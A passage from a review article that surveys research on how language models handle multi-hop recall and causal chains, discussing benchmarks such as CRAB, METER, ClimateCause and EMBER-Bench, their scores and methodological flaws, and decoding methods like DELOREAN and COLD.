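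Two experiments support this account. In one, the team trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, in the form of hidden states, and accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. In the other, they trained a model that ran the same four layers twice, so that the same weights handled both lookups. It got 97% right when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both were. The looped model had no more steps of computation than the original, so the original did not fail for lack of depth. On sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, the looped model scored 79% and 66% in the same two cases. These models are tiny, and a large model's training data contains most well-known facts in many contexts, so the account may apply best to new or rare facts, such as those Balesni and colleagues invented.

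Liu and colleagues challenge the idea that models look up one fact after another. If they did, every middle fact should appear in the hidden states before the final answer. The middle fact did appear first on two-hop questions, the kind that Biran and colleagues studied. But on questions with three or four hops, the final answer often appeared as early as a middle fact, or earlier. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, and the first middle fact at layer 5.6.

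If an answer appears in a model before the facts it depends on, the model can't have derived it from them. Liu and colleagues think that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, including some from later in the chain, and that deeper layers then pick out an answer. In their tests, the weaker GPT-J depended on this early recall more than Llama 3 did. When the models answered wrongly, either the early layers had recalled too little about the later hops or the deeper layers had failed to favor the answer over the intermediate facts. Liu and colleagues compare the early recall to intuition, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. Both models are also small and old. But if the comparison is right, a model can answer a question with several hops correctly through association, much as GPT-4o answered questions about familiar causes without needing the story.

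### Two hops with the facts in the prompt

All these questions require the model to recall facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed that requirement and still found failures. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then introduces three more and, for each, names someone in the first group born in the same year. It ends with an unfinished sentence about the birth year of someone in the second group. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to get from Bob to Ann and from Ann to 1987 to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years gets 33.3% right.

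Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion weights from scratch, most of them on a trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, and others used newer designs that need less computation on long texts. When the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, every model scored between 99.1% and 100%. On the two-hop version, only the 8-billion-weight transformers scored more than five points from the guessing rate. They got about 50%, which is what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

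The puzzle is only seven sentences long, so length did not cause the failures. Allen-Zhu also tried cities, colleges and other wordings, with similar results. The models had been trained only to predict the next token, not trained further to follow instructions or reason, so the test is a fairly direct measure of what models learn from ordinary text. After a trillion tokens, models of this size could barely join two stated facts without writing out any steps. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn to do this, but that three hops would then require even larger ones.

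### Frontier models answering at once

Much larger models can do more. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions about well-known facts and made the models answer without written reasoning. One question was which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

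| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. One of those questions starts from Che Guevara's age at death, 39. The best actress at the 39th Academy Awards was Elizabeth Taylor, who was born on the 27th of the month, and the 27th state to join the union was Florida. Models released since January 2026 may get further, and Greenblatt expected scores to keep improving.

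Compounding errors don't fully explain the drop. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same chance of success at every hop, its 60% on two-hop questions would imply about 46% on three hops and 36% on four. Its actual scores fell faster, as they would if the model were running out of layers. But the questions also differ in kind, and some facts are harder to recall than others. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell slightly.

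The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it has to respond. The filler raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question helped about as much. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because the model may sometimes have reasoned without the service showing it.

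Models do much worse when each step depends on the last than when they can recall facts in parallel. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, but 7.3% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The second set of questions left out atomic numbers as starting facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

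Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the hidden states of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as the models added two recalled numbers with filler in the prompt. When they answered wrongly, the hidden states still contained both numbers but not their sum, so the models had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

Greenblatt also tested stated links by giving Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel Prize in Physics winners by year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, still without written steps. Following a table is easier than following a story because it only requires matching strings, but the contrast suggests that recall accounts for much of the difficulty of multi-hop questions for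 a frontier model. The small models that Allen-Zhu trained had difficulty joining the links even when the prompt stated them.

### Chains of up to 128 links

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested chains of one to 128 links, with every link stated in the prompt. They gave 16 open-weight models rules such as "if X0 then X1" and "if X1 then X2", told them X0 was true, and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. The names were random strings, so the models couldn't rely on stored knowledge. Seven models were tuned to follow instructions and give short answers. The other nine could write long reasoning before they answered.

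Most models scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 links. At 128 links, all seven instruction-tuned models still got every chain right, but some reasoning models made mistakes. One small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 70%, a larger one scored 85%, and three others scored 95%, or one mistake in 20 trials.

The test has a serious flaw, which Islam and colleagues acknowledge. The correct answer was always "True", so a program that printed "True" without reading the rules would score 100%. The instruction-tuned models may have been doing something similar. Llama 3.1 8B got all 20 of its 128-link chains right with output limited to 128 tokens, too few to write out the chain. Yet the transformers of the same size that Allen-Zhu trained could barely join two links without written steps. Llama 3.1 has had more training than those models, but that is unlikely to have raised its limit from two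 links to 128.

The reasoning models' mistakes may even be a sign that they were working through the rules. A model that makes one error in about 360 steps will get all 128 links right about 70% of the time, while a model that always answers "True" makes no errors of this kind.

In another part of the test, the team kept the chain at four links and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. Most models still did well with 32 of them, though Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell to 90%. The larger DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, and three small models fell to 80% with 128. These drops show that the extra rules interfered with the models' answers, but because the correct answer was still always "True", a high score doesn't show that a model followed the chain.

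Contradictions lowered scores the most. The team used a five-link chain, added a statement that the item two steps along the chain was false, and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models scored 0%, and the seventh scored 0.3%. The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

This part of the test most closely resembles GPT-2's mistake about Sam, whose lack of savings conflicts only with a purchase that the reader has to infer. Here, a model has to follow two steps of the chain to detect the problem.

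However, the low scores are not clear evidence that models miss contradictions. The prompt included "Indeterminate" as an option but no instruction to use it when the rules conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer. A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on the long chains and 0% on the contradictions, which is almost exactly how the instruction-tuned models scored.

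### Chains of everyday events

Unlike rules of the form "if X0 then X1", causal links have exceptions. In *Com²*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested models on chains of ordinary events. They had GPT-4o-mini invent starting events and extend each into a chain of five events joined by four causal links. The instructions asked for chains that are common in real life but whose last event can't be guessed from the first alone. In the simplest task, the model reads the first event and picks its long-term outcome from several options.

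Two harder tasks used chains of the same length. In the "transition" task, one wrong option was the end of a chain that drifts away from its starting point. For example, a man skips breakfast, gets hungry and buys a sandwich, the shop makes a profit, and the profit pays for a second branch. Each link is plausible, but skipping breakfast didn't cause the second branch to open. In the "intervention" task, a sudden event interrupted the usual chain and turned it in a less common direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the 16 models.

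| | Plain chain | Drifting chain among the options | Interrupted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 47.0 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 48.4 | 32.2 |
| o1-mini | 80.0 | 47.8 | 30.0 |

Every column has the same number of links, yet the scores differ by about 50 points. Xiong and colleagues asked every model to reason in writing before it answered, so the difference can't come from lookups done without writing. Larger models and models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the 16 models got more than 34% of the interrupted chains right.

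Some of the difference may come from the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the chains, so the "correct" outcome is what that model considered likely. People scored 92% on average, but they could see the causal graph behind each question, so their score is evidence that the answers match the graphs, not that people would choose them unaided. The intervention questions look especially doubtful. According to the paper, the end of one chain is the right answer and the end of the other is a wrong option, but the published prompt told GPT-4o-mini to end both chains with the same event. If the final questions kept the shared ending, some of them have no single right answer.

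The drifting chains point to a problem that formal rules don't have. If each link in a real four-link chain holds 80% of the time, the last event follows from the first only about 41% of the time, even for a reader who understands every link. A model that treats "can cause" as "causes" will be too confident about the end of the chain, and more so as the chain gets longer. This error is separate from those that build up when a model misjudges the links.

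### How much the number of hops matters

The number of hops matters most when a model has to recall the links and can't write anything down. Under those conditions, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% on two hops to near chance on four, and GPT-4 could hardly manage two. GPT-2 also had to recall the links without writing them down when it filled the gap in Sam's story, so Kim was probably right that four hops were too many for it. The number of hops matters much less when a model can write out its steps. Every model wrote out its reasoning on the chains of everyday events, and the scores depended on what else was in the question.

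The mechanisms also give reason not to treat every hop as equally difficult. Zhang and colleagues could make the second of two hops succeed or fail by changing how the model had learned one fact. Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes skip the middle of a chain, so a model may answer a four-hop question correctly in fewer than four hops. Greenblatt's questions involve adding numbers, as in "the Nobel Prize winner in 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium", but the hop count excludes the addition.

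None of these experiments isolates the effect of chain length. Islam and colleagues came closest because they changed only the number of links, but every correct answer in their test was "True", so it can't show whether a model followed the links. A better test would remove one link from the chain in half the questions, making the correct answer "False".

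## Tests on news, reports, films and real forecasts

Yamin and colleagues chose a chain of events first and then had a model write the story, so they always knew the right answer. News and scientific writing describe events that have already happened, and the writers leave out whatever seems obvious. Nobody has the true causal graph of a real story, so researchers have to ask people to draw one, and people often disagree.

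### News stories

*CRAB* (Romanou, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) uses 173 articles about 20 big news stories from the previous ten years, such as Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. GPT-3 listed the main events in each article, two experts removed the bad entries, and the team put the remaining 384 events in order of time. For each of 2,730 pairs of events from the same story, seven crowd workers rated how strongly the events were causally linked, from 0 to 100.

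The crowd workers agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Three experts then settled the closest calls, about a quarter of the pairs. Their alpha was 0.70, but they saw the crowd's average first and only had to choose between neighboring classes.

GPT-3, GPT-4 and a small open model called Flan-Alpaca read the articles and rated the same pairs. The team sorted the ratings into four classes, from no causality to high causality, and compared them with the human ratings. They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model finds). Random guessing would score about 0.24. GPT-3 scored 0.258 and GPT-4 scored 0.547.

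All three models that Romanou and colleagues tested scored lowest on colliders. The paper concludes that models do worse on complex causal structures than on simple chains, but GPT-4 scored 0.449 on forks, 0.382 on chains and 0.251 on colliders, so complexity in general can't have been its problem. Colliders may be hard in the news because the causes compete. Twitter's loss of users, for example, had several possible causes, and a rater has to weigh each against the others. Dettki and colleagues found that newer models handle two competing causes well when the question states the links, which a news article may not do.

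GPT-4 also favored causes from the same article as the effect, a bias that a test on a single story could not reveal. When it had to pick the main cause of an event from four candidates, it scored 0.673 if the right cause came from the same article as the effect and 0.431 if it came from a different one. In a third of cases it wrongly chose an event from the same article. The bias is understandable because reporters tend to put a cause near its effect. Human raters gave 44% of same-article pairs a score above 80, compared with 24% of pairs from different articles.

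GPT-4 scored higher on the same task for stories from before 2022, when its training data ended, than for later ones (0.633 against 0.445). Memorization may explain some of the gap. But Flan-Alpaca's score also dropped, from 0.441 to 0.354, so the later stories may simply be harder.

### Causal graphs from whole papers

CRAB's articles were at most 250 words long. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) used entire academic papers, averaging about 40,000 characters. Each of the 292 papers was built around one causal loop diagram, a drawing of how the parts of a system affect each other. Economics students copied the links from the diagrams. Language models then removed the figures from the papers, along with passages that revealed the diagram's contents.

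The average diagram has 25 events and 37 links, and many of the "events" are quantities, such as annual rainfall. Ten models read the papers and tried to rebuild the diagrams. The team specified how many events to include, because the same system can be drawn in more or less detail. DeepSeek V3.2, a language model, graded the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with an F1 of 0.535, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.510. Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, with 0.295.

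Most of the errors were omissions. Claude scored 0.853 for precision and 0.305 for recall on links, so the links it gave were usually defensible, but it missed most of those in the diagram. Fewer than 1.1% of the links that matched the diagram ran in the wrong direction, although GPT-4o did get direction wrong in the reversed stories. This may be partly because most of the links in these papers are familiar, and a model doesn't need the text to know that rain affects the harvest and not the reverse.

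Saklad and colleagues conclude that the main problem is causal reasoning, since giving the models the names of all the events barely helped. Claude's score rose only from 0.535 to 0.551. But the 0.551 covers only links, while the 0.535 must also include credit for finding events, which is easier. Without the names, Claude's precision of 0.853 and recall of 0.305 on links give an F1 of at most 0.45. Its recall of links rose to 0.536 once it had the names, which suggests that finding the events was a large part of the difficulty. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two rounds of marking used different methods.

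The diagrams are also a strict standard. Between 85% and 90% of the models' links had some support in the paper, but only 17% to 33% matched a link in the diagram. Whoever drew each diagram chose a few dozen links from many reasonable ones, just as ART's crowd workers each chose one explanation from several. About 12% of the events in the diagrams do not appear in the text.

One of the papers is about farming in China's Qinba Mountains. In its diagram, rainfall, sunshine and farmland all affect grain output. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its graph, and it linked farmland to cash crops. Saklad and colleagues count these as failures to use a plain statement in the text. But the passage they quote says only that land and climate are basic conditions for farming, and gives this as the reason for choosing those three measures. R1's link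 between flexible loans and cash crops is harder to defend.

Paper length did little to lower the models' scores, which were between 0.03 lower and 0.08 higher on the longest quarter of the papers than on the shortest. Scores depended far more on how many of the diagram's events a paper mentioned. They were about half as high on papers that mentioned the fewest events as on papers that mentioned the most.

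### Three questions about one passage

A model may find the cause that a passage names and still not be able to use it. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three questions about each of 4,145 short passages. In one passage, a blocked artery starves a patient's heart muscle of blood, and the muscle gradually dies over four hours without treatment. The first question is what caused the lack of blood. The second is what will happen if doctors perform the standard procedure for reopening arteries, and the third is whether less muscle would have died if somebody had spotted the blockage at the first screening.

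The last two questions correspond to the doing and imagining layers of Pearl's hierarchy. The first is easier than its place in the hierarchy suggests, because the text gives the cause. Every question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included no worked examples or instructions to reason step by step.

| | Cause in the passage | Effect of a new action | Different past |
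|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2 | 78.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |

The passages are the same in every column, so harder text can't explain the drop of about 20 points or more. The models also couldn't rely much on stored knowledge, because the team had first shown each pair of events to three strong models without the passage. It kept only the pairs that all three judged to have no inherent causal link.

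Li and colleagues found that models got the first question wrong mainly by choosing facts that were in the passage but had nothing to do with the cause. On the other two, they added information that wasn't in the passage. For example, it would be an error to say that the procedure will halve the patient's risk of death, because the passage doesn't mention a risk of death.

Some of the drop may come from how the reference answers were written. A passage usually states what caused an event, but seldom what would have happened otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore wrote the counterfactual outcomes, which people then edited, and a careful reader could dispute more of these than of the stated causes. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o's score on the counterfactual question (66.2%), but raised Llama's to 67.4%.

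### Which events belong to a chain

*ClimateCause* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2023 synthesis report. Two experts in linguistics and argumentation marked 874 causal links in them, an average of about 14 for each statement that had any. Some links are within a single phrase. For example, "anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions" implies that humans cause emissions.

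Even the experts found this hard. They marked 11 statements separately and agreed every time on whether there was a causal claim, but they agreed less than chance would predict on which words signaled it. One expert marked the other statements, and the second checked the marking.

GPT-5.1 was good at judging whether an effect rises or falls when its cause rises, with an average F1 of about 0.87. It was much worse at chains, which the team defined as paths of at least three events. The model had to say whether each event belonged to a chain and, if so, whether it was at the start, middle or end. It received the full causal graph in one version of the task and only the statement and a list of events in the other. The table gives the average F1.

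| | With the graph | From the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the event belong to a chain? | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Where in the chain is it? | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Only 115 of the 512 events belong to a chain, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.37 on the first question. GPT-5.1 scored only slightly higher when it worked from the statement. It found most of the chain events but also included many that weren't in any chain.

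When the model had only the text, some of the extra events may have been reasonable inferences that the experts had not marked. That does not explain the errors it made when it had the graph, because finding a path of three events then takes no knowledge of the climate and could be done by a short computer program. Yet in 23 of the 45 statements without a chain, GPT-5.1 at least once named only one or two events as members, although a chain needs three. Its answers were also inconsistent. For instance, it left an event out of every chain in one answer and gave it a position in a chain in another. The results varied widely with the wording of the prompt, and the tests covered one model and one topic.

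### Coherent chains and unreliable judgments

In an earlier study, *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, members of the same team took 276 causal claims from arguments about climate change on Reddit and X. They asked nine models to list every chain of events that could connect each cause to its effect. The models produced 16,230 chains. One runs from rich countries to high waste, to methane from landfills, to a build-up of greenhouse gases, to climate change.

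The team chose 36 chains written by OpenAI's o1, two for each of 18 claims, and gave each chain to four communication students who did not know that a model had written it. By majority vote, the students judged every link to be causal in 27 chains and judged 24 chains to be coherent.

When asked to judge its own chain, a model nearly always agreed that each event caused the next, but it also accepted about half of the pairs in reverse order. Rewording the question from "Does A cause B?" to "Is B caused by A?" changed few answers about pairs in the original order but many more about reversed pairs. The team concludes that the models mainly match associated events and do little causal reasoning.

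Both findings can be true because the two tests require different abilities. The prompt for writing a chain gives the cause and the effect in order, so the direction is already settled and the model only has to recall events that people commonly mention between the two. Next-token training is good preparation for that. The students judged whether each step followed naturally from the one before, and steps based on familiar associations usually do. In the other test, the model is given two events without the surrounding chain and has to identify which one influences the other.

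The tests also define a good chain differently. A model counted as accepting a chain only if it answered yes to every link and no to every link reversed. If a model independently answers no to each reversed link half the time, only one four-link chain in 16 will pass. In one chain, climate change makes the oceans more acidic, which kills shellfish, which disrupts the food web, which makes fish populations collapse and puts species at risk of extinction. All four students accepted this chain, but only one model did. The collapse of fish populations can also disrupt the food web, so a model that answers yes to that reversed link is partly right, but its answer still counts as rejecting the chain.

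For each claim, the team had picked one chain that the models mostly accepted and one that they mostly rejected. The students disagreed with the models on half of the 36 chains. They approved 27 overall, so they must have approved about as many of the chains the models had mostly rejected as of those the models had mostly accepted.

The students' approval is also weak evidence, because they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. Their agreement was 0.084 on whether the links were causal and 0.035 on coherence, where 0 is chance. The study therefore suggests that models can write chains about general matters, such as waste and methane, that most readers will accept. It also suggests that neither the models nor the readers can reliably judge whether a chain is right.

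### Too many causes and too few

GPT-5.1 put too many events in chains, and the models in CRAB made a similar mistake. They tended to rate pairs of events as highly causal when people had rated them medium, and as medium when people had seen no causal link. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models recognize that events are related and mistake this for causation.

Averaging may partly explain the first of these errors. If four people rate a link at 100 and three rate it at 20, the average is 66, which counts as medium, so a model that agreed with the four would appear to exaggerate the link. The second error is harder to explain this way, because a pair averages below 20 only if most of the raters saw almost no connection.

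Models also make the opposite mistake and reject a cause that is there. When causes stated in the sentences from web pages conflicted with GPT-4o's stored knowledge, it denied about half of them. The links Claude missed in the academic papers look similar, but it probably left some of them out because it was choosing what to include.

A model could make both errors if it labels one event as the cause of another whenever the two seem to belong together. It would label evacuations as a cause of donations, because both follow hurricanes, and miss that streambank erosion raised prices even when the story includes that link. Making the model more cautious would fix the first error but worsen the second. Joshi and colleagues saw something like this when they trained Llama 2 to avoid the post hoc fallacy.

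The form of the question also matters. The passages in METER link events that models wouldn't otherwise connect, yet GPT-4o found the cause 87.9% of the time. Asking "Why did this happen?" assumes a cause, so a model can't answer that there was none. A yes-or-no question about the same two events lets the model rely on its prior assumptions instead of the passage. A test needs both unrelated events that seem connected and linked events that don't, with separate scores for each, because a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error.

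### Missing steps in films

*From Cause to Effect* (Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev, 2026) applies the task from Sam's story to film. A model watches a video, receives a first and a last event, and writes the events that lead from one to the other. The team made 205 chains from 20 short silent films and 1,031 from two-minute movie clips, with an average of six to eight events per chain. To score a model's chain, a small language model reads only that chain and answers multiple-choice questions about the middle of the story. If the chain leaves out the event a question depends on, the small model can't answer it.

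GPT-5.4-mini scored highest among models without special training. Its chains let the reader answer 29.5% of the questions about the movie clips and 23.4% of the questions about the silent films. People given the reference chains answered 94.2% of a sample of the questions correctly, so the questions were fair. The team did not measure how well people write the chains, and the commercial models it tested were small.

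In one film, a rescue worker's skis hit the propeller of a helicopter, which then falls from the mountain. GPT-4.1-mini instead wrote that the helicopter took off and approached the mountain. Like GPT-2's sentence about Sam's savings, this description fits the story's general situation but leaves out the event that explains the ending.

In the paper's breakdown by length, scores did not fall as the chains got longer, which contradicts the claim in its discussion section that models struggle "especially over long event sequences". Dialogue mattered much more than length. Models that could read the subtitles scored 11 to 20 points higher on clips with dialogue than on silent ones, and on the clips with dialogue, a model that saw only the subtitles did about as well as one that also saw the pictures. Characters often say why they are doing something, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

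A model may still be less likely to get a long chain entirely right than a short one. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, and most questions concern details, so a model that gets half of the details right can score the same on a chain of four events as on a chain of ten. Compounding errors would lower the share of chains without any mistake, which Ghermi and colleagues don't report. The models were also given the number of events to write in advance.

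### Tracing a cause and acting on it

*EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use a past event to decide what comes next. The team filmed 189 household chores in first person and stopped each video when the right next step depended on something that had happened earlier. The model has to choose the next action from four options. In one video, a person has to prepare a fruit plate with at least 12 grapes, and somebody else takes a few while the person isn't looking. Carrying the plate to the living room is wrong, because the plate needs more grapes first.

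For 151 of these moments, a second question gives the model the right action and asks which earlier clip made that action necessary. Across both kinds of question, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.2%, the highest of 16 models. GPT-6 Sol scored 46.2%, and two people averaged 98.3%.

At the 151 matched moments, the models identified the cause about half the time and the right action about a third of the time. The two had no visible connection. Models chose the right action in 33.6% of cases when they had picked the right clip and 34.2% when they had picked the wrong one. These results may be weaker evidence about causal understanding than they seem, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that knows the answer is "add grapes" can look for the clip with grapes in it without considering why the plate needs more.

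The team's next experiment is better evidence. Giving six models a written log of every completed action raised their accuracy in choosing the next action by only 1.6 points on average. Adding notes on what had gone wrong, and with what consequence, raised it by another 13.0 points. The models needed information about what an event had changed, which a list of events did not provide. Even with the notes, Gemini chose the wrong action more than a quarter of the time.

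Cai and colleagues also tried a causal prompt. Before choosing, the model had to write, in at most two sentences, whether any event had disrupted the task and what effect still mattered. Gemini's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 55.0%. It corrected 21 answers, including the one about the grapes, but got nine questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 31.1% to 34.4% for Qwen3.8 Flash and fell from 31.8% to 27.8% for the smaller Qwen3.8 27B, but both changes could be due to chance.

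Gemini may have improved because the prompt let it write before answering, rather than because of the causal wording. In the main tests, the team switched off hidden reasoning where it could, set it to the minimum elsewhere, and told the models not to explain their answers, so the prompt gave Gemini its first chance to write anything before answering. A control prompt that asked for two sentences of ordinary description would show whether writing about causes mattered.

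### What accurate forecasts show

AI systems now forecast real events about as well as the best people. In 2026, AI entries placed high in a cup open to both people and machines on Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities for future events. The leading bots also came close to matching professional forecasters that year.

A model that can't tell which events belong to a chain would be unlikely to produce these results. One reason for the contrast is that the tests used different systems. A forecasting bot may search the news, reason at length and combine several answers, while the models tested on household videos had to answer almost at once. The forecasts are also newer than most of the tests on real text.

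Another reason is that forecasting doesn't always require knowing causes. In the invented stories about sad movies, popcorn was a good clue to crying but didn't cause it, so a forecaster should still use it to predict who will cry. A forecaster who thinks popcorn makes people cry will score as well as one who knows it doesn't, unless the usual pattern changes, for example because somebody starts handing out popcorn.

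Forecasting contests score predictions against what happened, which directly tests only association, the lowest layer of Pearl's hierarchy. But old patterns can mislead when governments change rules, companies fail or wars start. A forecaster who keeps scoring well on questions about such changes probably has some grasp of their effects. A bot may get that grasp from reading what experts expect, but the best human forecasters read experts too, so this is a poor reason to dismiss the bots' success.

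Conditional questions come closer to testing causal knowledge. A forecasting contest could ask for the chance of a recession if a government raises taxes, and the chance if it doesn't. Only one of the two will happen, so only one forecast can be scored. Even then, governments may raise taxes because the economy is already in trouble or because it is strong, so a tax rise is partly evidence about the chance of a recession as well as a possible cause of one.

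Randomized experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. Forecasting how many more patients will survive with a new drug in such a trial means forecasting the drug's effect. A bot that predicted trial results as well as experts, before anyone had published them, would show general causal knowledge. These forecasts still couldn't test Sam's case, because nobody can score a forecast of what he would have found in the box if the thief had stayed at home.

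## Fixes applied when the model answers

GPT-4o gave wrong answers to questions about reversed stories, even though a program could read the right answers from a graph GPT-4o had drawn. So a model can have the information it needs and still fail to use it. Researchers have tried to improve models' answers without changing their weights by steering the choice of words, searching for evidence, and having copies of a model discuss a question. Success with such a method shows that the knowledge was already in the model, but failure doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, because the method may be unable to bring it out.

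### Revising a draft to fit the ending

A model that writes from left to right normally finishes its explanation before it gets to the ending. DELOREAN, the method in *Back to the Future*, lets the ending change the explanation afterwards. In Sam's story, it would work like this:

1. GPT-2 reads that Sam wanted a computer and drafts an explanation, such as "He didn't save enough money." For each position in the draft, the program keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary, so that the draft can change gradually.
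2. GPT-2 calculates how probable the real ending is after the first event and the draft. The mismatch is −Σ log P(z_n | X, Y, z_1, …, z_{n−1}), where X is the first event, Y is the draft and z_n is the nth token of the ending.
3. The program works out which changes to the draft's scores would make the ending more probable, and shifts the scores a little in that direction. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the draft changes.
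4. GPT-2 goes through the draft again from left to right. The program mixes its new scores with the corrected ones, so that the sentence still follows from the beginning.
5. The program turns the scores into a sentence, saves it and starts another round. At the end, BERT picks the saved sentence that fits best between the two events.

Kim says that in the second step GPT-2 writes its own ending, which the program compares with the real one. In the original method, GPT-2 only scores the real ending.

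The two directions match the two factors in Bhagavatula and colleagues' formula. The left-to-right pass favors explanations that are likely after the beginning, and the correction favors those that make the ending likely. Crowd workers rated the results on 100 ART stories from 0 to 1. Every system used the same small GPT-2, and even the plain version's input included the ending, placed before the beginning.

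| | Fit with beginning | Fit with ending | Fit with both | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.53 |
| Plain GPT-2, best of 20 attempts | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.236 | 0.98 |
| DELOREAN | 0.522 | 0.325 | 0.297 | 1.38 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.510 | 0.375 | 0.314 | 3.46 |
| People | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.783 | 8.25 |

Having GPT-2 write 20 explanations and BERT choose one achieves about two thirds of DELOREAN's gain over plain GPT-2, raising the fit with both events from 0.108 to 0.236. Using the ending to correct the explanations adds another 0.061. Part of GPT-2's failure was therefore in choosing an explanation, since it could often write a better one than its first.

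DELOREAN scored nearly as high as the fine-tuned model in these ratings, but when judges compared the two directly, they preferred the fine-tuned model's explanation 36% of the time and DELOREAN's 21%. They preferred a human explanation to DELOREAN's 86% of the time. In one of its successes, the story ends with a totaled car, and DELOREAN wrote that the car "is hit by a car". A totaled car almost implies a crash, whereas a reader has to infer a purchase before they can explain an empty box.

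### Sampling under a combined score

DELOREAN switches between fitting the beginning and fitting the ending. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, put both demands into one score and sampled sentences according to it. The probability of a sentence y is

p(y) = exp(λ_1 f_1(y) + λ_2 f_2(y) + …) / Z

Each f measures one thing the sentence should do, each λ sets how much that counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For ART, the score has four parts:

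- how fluently the sentence continues the first event
- how fluently it leads into the ending, according to a model that reads from right to left
- how probable the ending is after the sentence
- how many of the ending's keywords the sentence contains, leaving out those already in the beginning

Nobody can calculate this score for every possible sentence, so COLD starts with GPT-2's own continuation and improves it. Like DELOREAN, it represents the draft as scores for every token. At each of 2,000 steps, it moves the draft toward a higher total score and adds random noise, which shrinks over time. The noise lets the draft escape from a poor sentence that no small change would improve. To keep the sentence grammatical, COLD then chooses each word from GPT-2's most likely next words, taking the one with the highest score in the draft. It generates several sentences this way and keeps the best.

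DELOREAN and COLD are designed to bring a story's ending into the model's explanation of events. Qin and colleagues had crowd workers rate explanations for 200 ART stories on a five-point scale. For fit with the whole story, a GPT-2 that never saw the ending averaged 2.70, DELOREAN 2.87 and COLD 2.96. For fit with the ending alone, the scores were 2.68, 2.83 and 3.06. These gains are small given what the methods are designed to do, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately.

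The team also removed parts of the score one at a time and had people rate 125 stories. Removing the keywords hurt most, lowering the overall rating from 2.83 to 2.69, compared with 2.77 without the probability of the ending and 2.80 without the right-to-left model. These differences are small enough that the order could be due to chance. If the order is right, the most useful part of the score was also the crudest, since it rewards a sentence about Sam for containing "box" whether or not the sentence explains why the box was empty.

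The modest gains suggest that reading direction was only part of GPT-2's problem. Both methods depend on GPT-2's estimate of how likely the ending is. If GPT-2 assigns an empty box about the same probability after failed savings as after a theft, the correction has no basis for replacing one with the other. Some of COLD's shortfall may also come from its search, since its sampling steps aren't guaranteed to produce samples from the distribution that the score defines.

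### How far the methods fell short of fine-tuning

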